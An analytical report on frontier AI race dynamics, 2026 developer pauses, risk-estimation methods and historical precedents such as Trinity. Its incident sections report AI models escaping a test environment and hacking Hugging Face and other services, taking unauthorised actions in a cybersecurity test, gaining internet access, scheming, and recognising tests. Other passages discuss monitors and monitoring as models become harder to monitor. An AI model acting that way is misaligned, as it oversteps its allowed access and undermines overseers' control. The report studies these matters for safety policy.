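Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. When more firms split the same total resources, they spend a larger share on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number.

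The result about fragmentation follows from a fixed pool of resources, in which anything a firm uses for speed is unavailable for safety. Oddly, it implies that if a developer closed and its chips and staff went to its competitors, the risk would fall because the industry would be less fragmented. That conclusion would be doubtful if the developer were much more careful than the companies that took over its resources.

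### How much of the incentive comes from the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much each motive contributes to racing. In the paper's model, three identical companies each choose how much of their computing power to use to make models more capable. The race runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three, and a company that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

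Gan calculates how far one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a company would accept it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which for small risks is almost the same as probability. The required reduction is:

*N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π*

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early finish improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers, the total is about 8.3 percentage points a month:

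- Discounting contributes 0.25 points, because a company prefers income now to the same income later.
- The shared hazard contributes 0.5 points, because each company counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds.
- The contest for the prize contributes 7.5 points.

If one rule bound all three companies, their relative positions would not change, and they would together accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 points.

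The contest looks dominant partly because Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research and then chose the value of κ that would make them do so. He can still fairly conclude that discounting and the shared hazard alone would not produce such a fast race. Most of his other inputs are also illustrative, including a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed, which he took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

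| Scenario | Length of the race | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows to the common-rule pace | Varies by company | 57% |
| A common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate decisions, but speed does not affect the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

Gan finds that removing the contest accounts for 91% of the difference between racing and the unlimited common rule if he removes it before the shared hazard and 39% if he removes it afterwards, an average of 65%. The average falls to 44% when he starts from a 25% risk instead of 75%. Both motives therefore matter, and their relative importance depends on how dangerous AI is, which people dispute.

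The second row of the table is most relevant to a developer deciding alone. The developer's two rivals cut their research from 50% of computing power to 35%, but the risk falls by only 27% as much as it would if all three slowed down that far. The companies also race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which undoes between 26% and 34% of the resulting reduction in risk.

Whether rivals slow down depends on the assumed size of the prize. When one of N companies holds back slightly, its rivals slow down if the prize is more than N × (N − 2) times what each company would have without it, and speed up if it is less. With two companies, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize must be more than three times as large, and with four, more than eight times. Gan set it at exactly three times, which with three companies is the point where rivals don't respond to a small act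 of restraint. They would have slowed down if the assumed prize were slightly larger, and sped up if it were slightly smaller.

On his assumptions, a short delay would have little effect on either the developer's prospects or the risk of catastrophe. If one of the three companies slowed its research enough to finish six weeks later, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 31%, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 74%.

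### Careful and careless developers

In the models by Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan, competitors may differ in capability or position, but none is simply better at safety than the others. For a developer worried about careless rivals, that is the difference that matters most. The models can therefore show that a race is worse than coordination, but not whether a careful developer should drop out of one.

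In a comment on StanislavKrym's online post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley supposes that things would go well about 80% of the time with Anthropic moving quickly, but only 60% of the time with anyone else doing so. Stopping alone would then be a bad bet. The arithmetic is right, but nobody has measured the 20-percentage-point difference between companies on which it depends. The incidents of July 2026 involved models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is some reason to doubt that the difference is so large.

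In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. A leader that pauses and lets a rival catch up might therefore lead that rival to take fewer risks, both because the rival is no longer behind and because it might return the leader's caution. But if the leader falls behind, it may be tempted to take risks itself. Companies also have much more at stake than the participants did, so they may behave differently.

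### OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in the summer

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs continued, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended.

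OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the pause: the incident, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI wanted time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. It said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give a figure. It estimated that monitoring takes extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work uses. The pause did not keep Astra off the market for long; OpenAI had begun to roll it out as GPT-6 Astra by early September, according to Fortune (2026).

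Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported on 2 September that Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models, for several weeks. Anthropic was reacting to its own incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. It had also started moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, well before OpenAI's pause. Some people in the industry attributed the pauses to the employees' open letter on pacing, which both companies had endorsed. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that restraint spreads from one company to another, but they show that two close competitors could slow some of their work at about the same time without a law or formal agreement.

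Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Fudenberg and Koh's work supports him, because a firm can only respond to restraint it can see.

### OpenAI's autumn pause and a shelved model

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In the same period it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not meet its standards in alignment tests. OpenAI has said that its stricter requirements slow its releases, but it has not quantified the effect of either decision. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

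Anthropic also held some models back in the autumn. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company "recently" postponed some launches because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were not good enough. It also limited its staff's use of another model while it strengthened its controls. Amodei called these delays costly. His reasons concerned Anthropic's own safeguards, so they do not show that the company was copying OpenAI, but the delays are hard to reconcile with the idea that it rushed to exploit OpenAI's difficulties.

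In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei says Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, the longest delay he has described. Withholding a finished model protects the public from misuse, but it also hides what the developer can do. By Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, a long gap between building a model and releasing it makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, unless rivals or outside evaluators can see inside the company.

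### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, which a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and he would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough.

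Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff away from work on advancing the frontier. Amodei gave no financial cost, but he called six weeks "very substantial" given how close his American rivals are.

Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would use the time and computing power for later stages of their training. Moving 100 people is harder to explain that way. Still, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported earlier in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. At that speed, Anthropic gives up about as much progress in a six-week delay as it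 would have in a 12-week delay a year earlier, but the delay may only slightly slow its work over the whole year.

Rivals had little time to respond to Anthropic's delay. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra before the public knew of the delay, and published its own proposal for shared limits on the day the delay was announced, so neither can have been a reaction to the announcement. Lotz reported Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait on the same day, so rivals had equally little time to respond to that. A two-week wait should disadvantage Anthropic less than the pretraining delay, but Anthropic would have to repeat it with every frontier model.

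### What the pauses cannot show

Nobody can observe what would have happened without these pauses. OpenAI may have prevented a second and worse escape in August, or there may have been nothing to prevent. Pausing may also have driven some of its customers or researchers to competitors. The absence of a catastrophe proves little either way, because most people on both sides of the argument would have expected none in any particular fortnight.

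The companies also chose when to pause. They are more likely to pause when a delay would do them little harm, or when an incident has frightened their rivals too, so the response to these pauses may not predict what would happen if one company stopped for a year while the others felt safe. Even if a pause slowed the whole industry, whether it made the industry safer would depend on how the companies used the time.

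### How close the followers are

*Racing to the Precipice* gives a formula in which the level of safety a leader can maintain without being overtaken is proportional to its lead, if capabilities are public. Supporters and critics of a delay should therefore both want to know the size of the lead. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, about a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese one, or about an eighth of a 12-month lead.

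These figures suggest that losing the lead to another American company is a more immediate danger than losing it to a Chinese one. A developer that fears authoritarian states much more than domestic competitors should be less alarmed by its short lead over American rivals, because being overtaken by one of them would not hand the technology to China.

American developers' lead depends partly on having more computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. This compares two sites, not two countries, and nobody can convert it directly into months of lead. But a shortage of chips would limit how much a Chinese developer could speed up in response to an American pause, because it may already be using most of the chips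 it has.

Followers can make up for some of that shortage by copying. In July, Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one (Seth, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, 2026). Anthropic was arguing for tighter export controls at the time, so it had a reason to stress the threat. But if it is right about distillation, a leader that withholds its next model gives followers less to learn from, so they might slow down too.

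### Observations that would settle the matter

The most useful evidence would be a record of rivals' plans from before they heard about a pause: when they planned to start training runs, how much computing power they had set aside, and when they expected to release models. Independent evaluators already work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. If evaluators at its competitors kept such records, they could see whether a competitor brought its plans forward, postponed them or left them unchanged.

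If rivals cut safety work to speed up, the case for releasing early would become much stronger. If they kept to their existing pace, a pause would remove the developer's own added risk for as long as it lasted, and the case for releasing early would depend on showing that whoever took the lead was more dangerous. If they also held back, without having had an incident of their own, the fear of falling behind would look exaggerated.

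The last result would also confirm Amodei's idea that good practices spread in a Race to the Top. Anthropic's policy rests on the opposite worry, that careless companies would set the pace. Both could be true if companies copy only the practices that place little burden on them. It would then matter a great deal whether a six-week delay is a small burden.

Evaluators would have to keep watching after the rival caught up, because in Fudenberg and Koh's cooperative equilibrium the follower always rushes to close the gap and only then slows down. An evaluator who looked only at the first month would see the rival speeding up and might wrongly conclude that restraint had failed.

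Anthropic's pretraining delay is a better test than the summer pauses because the company says no incident prompted it. The 14-day wait could give evaluators many cases to compare, since Anthropic will repeat it with each frontier model, but rivals' reactions to such a short wait may be too small to detect.

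## Whether AI risk can be estimated well enough for these tests

A developer could know exactly how rivals respond to a pause and still not know how dangerous their models are, or its own. Whoever enforces a fixed limit has to know a model's absolute risk. A duty holder applying the gross disproportion test has to know how much a safeguard reduces risk. A developer that wants to release a model to keep the total risk down has to know how much danger its rivals would cause if it did not release it. A public authority deciding on exceptions might need all three. The effect of a safeguard is the easiest of these to measure, and the danger from rivals is the hardest.

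### How much a safeguard helps

A developer can test a model with and without a safeguard and count the failures. Feakins and colleagues give an example from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies misaligned AI. The two used a new training method to reduce scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. The rate of scheming in tests fell from over 10% to under 1%.

Such tests can be fairly precise. If a filter blocks 300 harmful requests in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1% of the time, as long as the requests resemble those of real attackers. But attackers adapt, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

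ALARP also requires more than the percentage by which a safeguard reduces risk, because removing 90% of a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 is worth a thousand times as much as removing 90% of a one-in-a-million risk. The duty holder can often manage without a precise estimate of the absolute risk by working out how small the risk would have to be before the safeguard was no longer worth its cost.

Suppose a disaster would kill 1 million people, a safeguard would remove 90% of the risk for a year, each death avoided is worth $3 million, and the disproportion factor is 10. The developer could refuse a filter that costs $50 million a year only if the yearly risk without it is below about 1 in 540,000. Nobody can show that a frontier model is that safe, so the developer has to install the filter. The developer could refuse a delay that costs $7.8 billion if the risk is below about 1 in 3,500, and well-informed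 people could disagree about whether the risk is that low. The gross disproportion test is therefore usable today for cheap safeguards, but its result for expensive ones depends on the absolute risk.

### The absolute risk of a model

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons why absolute risk is hard to estimate. There have been few incidents to learn from, so analysts have to rely on modelling and expert judgment, which work poorly for rare catastrophes and for dangers nobody has thought of. Researchers also have a poor understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers and society's weak points.

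A record without catastrophes is weak evidence that the risk is low. By a standard statistical rule, if no catastrophe has occurred in N years, an analyst can rule out only yearly risks above about 3/N. To confirm a yearly limit of 1 in 5,000 this way, developers would have to run comparable models for about 15,000 model-years without a catastrophe, but they replace their models within months.

The alternative is to estimate each step towards a disaster. For a biological attack, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about five steps: coming up with the idea, then acquiring, multiplying, formulating and releasing the weapon. This would make it harder for a company to steer the overall estimate towards a convenient answer. However, if each of the five estimates is wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the overall estimate is wrong by a factor of 32. Independent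 errors would partly cancel, leaving a typical error of about a factor of five, but assessors who rely on the same research may share its mistakes.

An estimate that rough could distinguish a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but it could not show that a model was just inside a limit of 1 in 5,000. Estimates for loss of control would be rougher still, because analysts have no record of past catastrophes to study, whereas for terrorism they can at least study attacks made without AI.

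Experts offer personal estimates, such as the one in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. But that estimate is about AI in general, so nobody can use it to work out how much risk a single release would add.

### The danger from rivals

The total-risk comparison requires the developer to estimate the absolute risk of its own model and of several models it cannot test, and to forecast how its release would change what rivals do.

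A developer that knows its own model perfectly can still make the wrong decision if it misjudges its rivals' risk. In the earlier invented example, rivals' risk was 5%, so a release that added 1 percentage point of risk had to cut rivals' risk by a fifth to offset its own. If rivals' risk were 20%, a cut of one twentieth would be enough. If it were 0.5%, even eliminating it would not be enough.

Koessler and colleagues found it unclear whether a baseline should include models that competitors are expected to release. They warned that if it does, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

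Some of the missing information would be easy to share. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's decision to publish how its perplexity scores have changed over time, to help establish a common measure of progress. If its competitors did the same, each developer would know roughly how close the others were, but not how good their safeguards were or what they would do if it paused. For now, a developer can make an informed guess about the danger from rivals, but no one else can check it.

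### Thresholds that inform a decision

Because the estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not yet determine them. A company would decide how much risk was acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push risk above that level without safeguards. It would rely mainly on tests for those capabilities, since testers can measure what a model can do more reliably than the harm it will cause. If a risk estimate crossed the threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. Koessler and colleagues thought risk thresholds should play a larger role if estimates improved.

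Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. If the threshold only informs the company's decision, competition can still affect that decision, because Koessler and colleagues include among the other considerations whether a competitor is likely to release a similar model soon. Supporters of a fixed limit could fairly object that competitive pressure can still override such a threshold.

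Since then, developers have mostly adopted capability thresholds without saying what level of risk the thresholds are meant to achieve. The research organisation SaferAI documented this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment that it later revised. SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it.

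| Part of the framework | Lowest | Median | Highest | Best practice from every company combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5% | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest. The last column shows what a company could score by copying the best practice its competitors had already adopted on each criterion. That score is lowest for analysing and evaluating risks, which covers how much risk a company will tolerate, so copying one another would help companies least there.

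No company defined the risk it would tolerate by combining a probability with a severity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, and xAI used a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither company said how likely such harm would have to be to become unacceptable. No company committed to a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse either, such as a filter that attackers get around less than 1% of the time. This omission is harder to excuse than the missing probabilities, because testers can measure how often safeguards fail.

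Ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for tracking changes in outside danger, such as attackers becoming more skilled. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the ten, although both had clauses that let them compare their own risk with their competitors'.

These scores measure what companies published rather than what they did, so a company could score badly despite having good private estimates, or score well by writing down a poor procedure. SaferAI calls its standard aspirational. It had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that SaferAI assessed (version 2.2), in February 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

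The second *International AI Safety Report* found no clear method for setting acceptable levels of risk. Without an agreed level, even excellent estimates could not show whether a risk is acceptable. Safety cases have the same problem. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so a developer needs to know what is unacceptable before it can finish the argument.

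### OpenAI's safety case guidelines

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines for documenting the safety of its frontier training runs. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

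Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the guidelines in more detail. The documentation has to cover how training discourages misaligned behaviour, how the company isolates the model, and how it monitors the model in real time. Someone outside the team that wrote the case then looks for flaws in the argument and independently assesses the risk in a dissent report. Senior leaders in research and safety review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, training stops automatically.

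The dissent report and the vetoes could make it harder for a team to hide unfavorable findings. But the requirements Bu describes cover safeguards and procedures and set no maximum level of risk, so two reviewers could agree on every fact in a safety case and still disagree about whether to veto the run.

OpenAI also has to give people time to use these procedures. Months before its models broke out of a test environment in July, two employees warned executives that security was inadequate, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit and blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader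 who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026)). He thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Some of the evidence may also be getting weaker. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, warn in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. One of them had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme. If they are right, a monitor's success with one model may be little evidence of how well it will work with the next.

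### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes its own assessment of the risk from its models. In August it raised its rating for one risk, models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, including attacks that three of its models had carried out during internal tests. It is encouraging that these incidents changed the rating, but the labels do not show whether Anthropic thought the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

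In the misalignment section of its report, Anthropic builds its case from a series of claims. For example, it argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have a severe, unknown misalignment that affects their behaviour across many situations. If a model did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Suppose, for illustration, that "very unlikely" means a chance of 1% to 10%, and "somewhat likely" means 55% to 75%. The chance that a model has such a flaw and the safeguards fail to contain it is then between 0.25% and 4.5%. The chance of a catastrophe could be far lower, since the model would also have to attempt one and be capable of it. But the top of the range is 18 times the bottom, and nobody could use these words to check whether a model was within a limit of 1 in 5,000.

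Feakins and colleagues note that safety engineers in established industries also accept qualitative arguments. People can use these arguments to identify which safeguards matter most and where the reasoning is weak. They are less useful for deciding whether a developer's own risk is smaller than the reduction it hopes to cause in its rivals' risk.

A risk report can also be wrong about simpler facts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, so Anthropic downgraded its February verdict. Better forecasting would not have prevented this mistake, because a filter's measured success rate does not apply to exchanges where the filter is off.

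Outside review could catch some errors, if reviewers can see enough. Three METR researchers reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but they could not check in the company's systems whether each filter was on.

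### When the possible harm has no limit

Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite. They suggest ALARP eases this problem because it lets whoever is responsible for the risk deploy the system once the burden of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

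Weighing a precaution's cost against the reduction in risk works only if that reduction has a finite value. If the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability has infinite benefit, and no cost can be disproportionate to it. The developer would have to take every precaution that helped at all, including not building the model.

Counting a finite number of deaths gives almost the same result. At $3 million for each of eight billion deaths, with a disproportion factor of 10, the test requires a delay that costs $7.8 billion if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 31 million. No developer could show that a useful delay would lower the chance by less than that. The duty holder therefore has to decide which extinction scenarios are credible enough to include, and this decision matters more than any of the figures.

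The other tests work better when the potential harm is unlimited. A fixed limit on the probability of extinction can be applied without putting a price on extinction. In the total-risk comparison, only the probabilities matter if the developer and its rivals could cause the same catastrophe, because its severity is the same on both sides.

### Caution about rivals

When HSE cannot estimate a risk with confidence, it makes cautious assumptions, and more cautious ones as the possible consequences grow. It builds credible accident scenarios, from the most likely bad case to the worst possible one, and leans towards the worst when uncertainty is large. It does not accept a lack of scientific proof as a reason to leave out a precaution. For a frontier model that might help somebody start a pandemic, this approach would require strong safeguards before anyone could prove the model was dangerous.

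A developer can try to use the same reasoning to justify hurrying. If it does not know how careless its rivals are, caution might seem to mean assuming the worst about them and staying ahead. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this worry, since the company does not promise to delay when it cannot tell how careful its competitors are.

A developer can be cautious about both its own model and its rivals, but it has to apply the same assumptions to releasing and to holding back. Suppose it assumes the worst about its rivals and puts their risk at 15% if it holds back. It does not know whether its release would make them a fifth safer or a fifth more dangerous, or whether its own model would add 1% or 3%. The approximate totals are:

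| Decision | Rivals become safer | Rivals become more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 15% | 15% |
| Release, adding 1% | 13% | 19% |
| Release, adding 3% | 15% | 21% |

Dangerous rivals pose a risk whether or not the developer releases its model. Assuming the worst about them increases both the possible gain from a release and the possible loss if the release makes them hurry. To justify a hasty release, the developer must also make the optimistic assumption that rivals would respond well to it.

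In this example, a cautious developer would hold the model back, because releasing it could raise the risk by up to 6 percentage points and lower it by at most 2. But if the release might halve rivals' risk and could not make them more dangerous, the possible gain would be 6.5 points and the possible loss only 3, so a cautious developer would release. A cautious developer therefore needs some evidence about how rivals respond before it can decide.

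It can still settle smaller ones. If a few weeks of testing would greatly narrow the estimated range of the developer's own risk, the developer has good reason to wait unless it has evidence that those weeks would let a more dangerous rival take the lead.

### Evidence that would make a comparison usable

Developers could start by replacing words such as "low" with probability ranges and saying who made each estimate. A regulator could specify the disasters developers must consider, including how many people each would kill. Otherwise a developer could pass the gross disproportion test by assuming a milder accident than its competitors.

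People can check forecasts of small failures against what happens, whereas they can't wait for many catastrophes to check forecasts of those. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. Assessors could go further and predict, before each quarter, how often models would escape a test environment, how often attackers would get past a filter, and how often monitors would miss bad behaviour. If OpenAI's assessors had recorded their estimate of the chance of an escape before July, outsiders would now have some idea of how far to trust their next estimate. Repeated bad forecasts of small failures would be a clear warning about an assessor's forecasts of disasters, though good ones would not guarantee that the disaster forecasts were good too.

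Estimating the risk of deliberate misuse would require combining the companies' test results with governments' intelligence about attackers. Comparing companies would require the same evaluators to run the same tests at each one. The evaluators would need enough access to check that safeguards were switched on, and no company could have a veto over their findings. Korbak and colleagues urge OpenAI to keep its promise of ongoing, employee-like access for independent evaluators, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for their future work with Anthropic.

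Even then, evaluators would produce ranges rather than exact figures. If a release would add between 0.5 and 1 percentage points of risk and lower rivals' risk by between 2 and 4, the case for it would be clear despite the uncertainty. If it would add between 0.1 and 3 points and lower rivals' risk by between 0 and 4, the evidence would not show whether the release was justified, and the decision would depend on who had to prove their case, which in Edwards was the mine owner.

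## Whether exceptions made under rivalry stay limited

An authority that grants an exception because of a dangerous rival expects it to cover one case and to end when the danger passes. Three cases in which governments accepted unusual risks under pressure from an enemy are documented well enough to check how well such limits held: the atomic bomb project, the American nuclear arsenal and a British aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan.

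### Trinity and the burning atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to work on the theory of the atomic bomb, which the United States wanted to build before Germany did. Edward Teller pointed out that the explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever occurred on Earth. It might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and if the fusion released enough heat to ignite the surrounding air, the fire would spread across the planet.

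Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the full calculation in Los Alamos report LA-602 in 1946, a year after the first test. They asked whether fusion in air could release energy faster than the air lost it. The main loss is radiation from hot electrons, which escapes because air is transparent enough. Wherever they were unsure, they chose the assumption that made ignition more likely. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react almost every time they collide at high energy, and that the energy stays where the reaction released it. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

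The three physicists called the ratio of energy losses to gains the safety factor. It fell as the air got hotter and reached a minimum of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. A bomb would have to burn about 1,500 tonnes of fissile material with perfect efficiency to heat a large enough ball of air to that temperature. The bomb in the first test contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the conclusion that radiation losses "always overcompensate the gains". The physicists still wanted more research, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

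LA-602 contains no probability of disaster. The figure often attached to the story, three in a million, comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, Oppenheimer's superior in 1942. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck wrote that Compton would proceed only if the chance was below three in a million. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the figure as "slightly less" than one in three million, which is about nine times smaller. The physicist H. C. Dudley revived the story in 1975. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance at all. Neither figure comes with a calculation, so they are poor evidence that anyone measured the risk and then accepted it.

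Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, quotes Compton as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. On this view, even a war against Hitler could not raise the limit on acceptable risk. The physicists went ahead because they had concluded that the danger did not exist, so they never had to decide whether beating Germany could justify it.

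Very few people took part in that decision. Oppenheimer told Compton about Teller's idea. Bethe, who did the first calculation, said Compton never saw it. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and the scientists who assessed the danger belonged to the country that would benefit from the bomb. Ord doubts that one nation, let alone a handful of scientists, had the right to decide for everyone else. He suggests that a separate team could have repeated the analysis while another argued against going ahead.

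Ord also gives a reason to distrust such calculations. In 1954, Los Alamos scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would release the energy of five million tons of TNT. It released three times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not contribute. An error that large would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6. However, the physicists' pessimistic assumptions left extra room, and no bomb could reach the temperature at which the factor was that low.

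Germany's leaders heard of a similar danger. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a nuclear reaction might continue without stopping, and Heisenberg gave no final answer. Hitler joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire. Each side's programme could therefore have exposed the other to a risk that the other could not check.

Fear of a German bomb had justified the Manhattan Project's hurry and secrecy, but both continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. By the Trinity test on 16 July, the bomb had other uses, in the war with Japan and in negotiations with Stalin.

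### Acceptable odds of an accidental explosion

After World War II, American officials had to decide how often they could tolerate a nuclear weapon going off by accident. In 1955 an Army office estimated what size of nuclear explosion would have done as much damage as each of the country's major catastrophes of the previous 50 years. Because the country had survived those disasters, the office inferred that it could also survive accidental explosions at a similar rate.

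The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957) built on that study. The Army had proposed the peacetime rates below and wartime rates about ten times higher. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton is 1,000 kilotons.

| Size of explosion | Acceptable chance per year in peacetime |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 1 in 20 |
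| 1 to 10 kilotons | 1 in 125 |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 1 in 500 |
| 100 to 1,000 kilotons | About 1 in 3,300 |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 1 in 20,000 |
| Over 10 megatons | 1 in 100,000 |

Together, the peacetime rates allow about one accidental nuclear explosion every 17 years, most likely a small one. The Special Weapons Project thought the rate for the smallest weapons was too lax and proposed a stricter one, since the original gave only a 60% chance of ten years without an accident. It also doubted that people would react to a nuclear accident as they do to a flood, because they would blame the military and the scientists.

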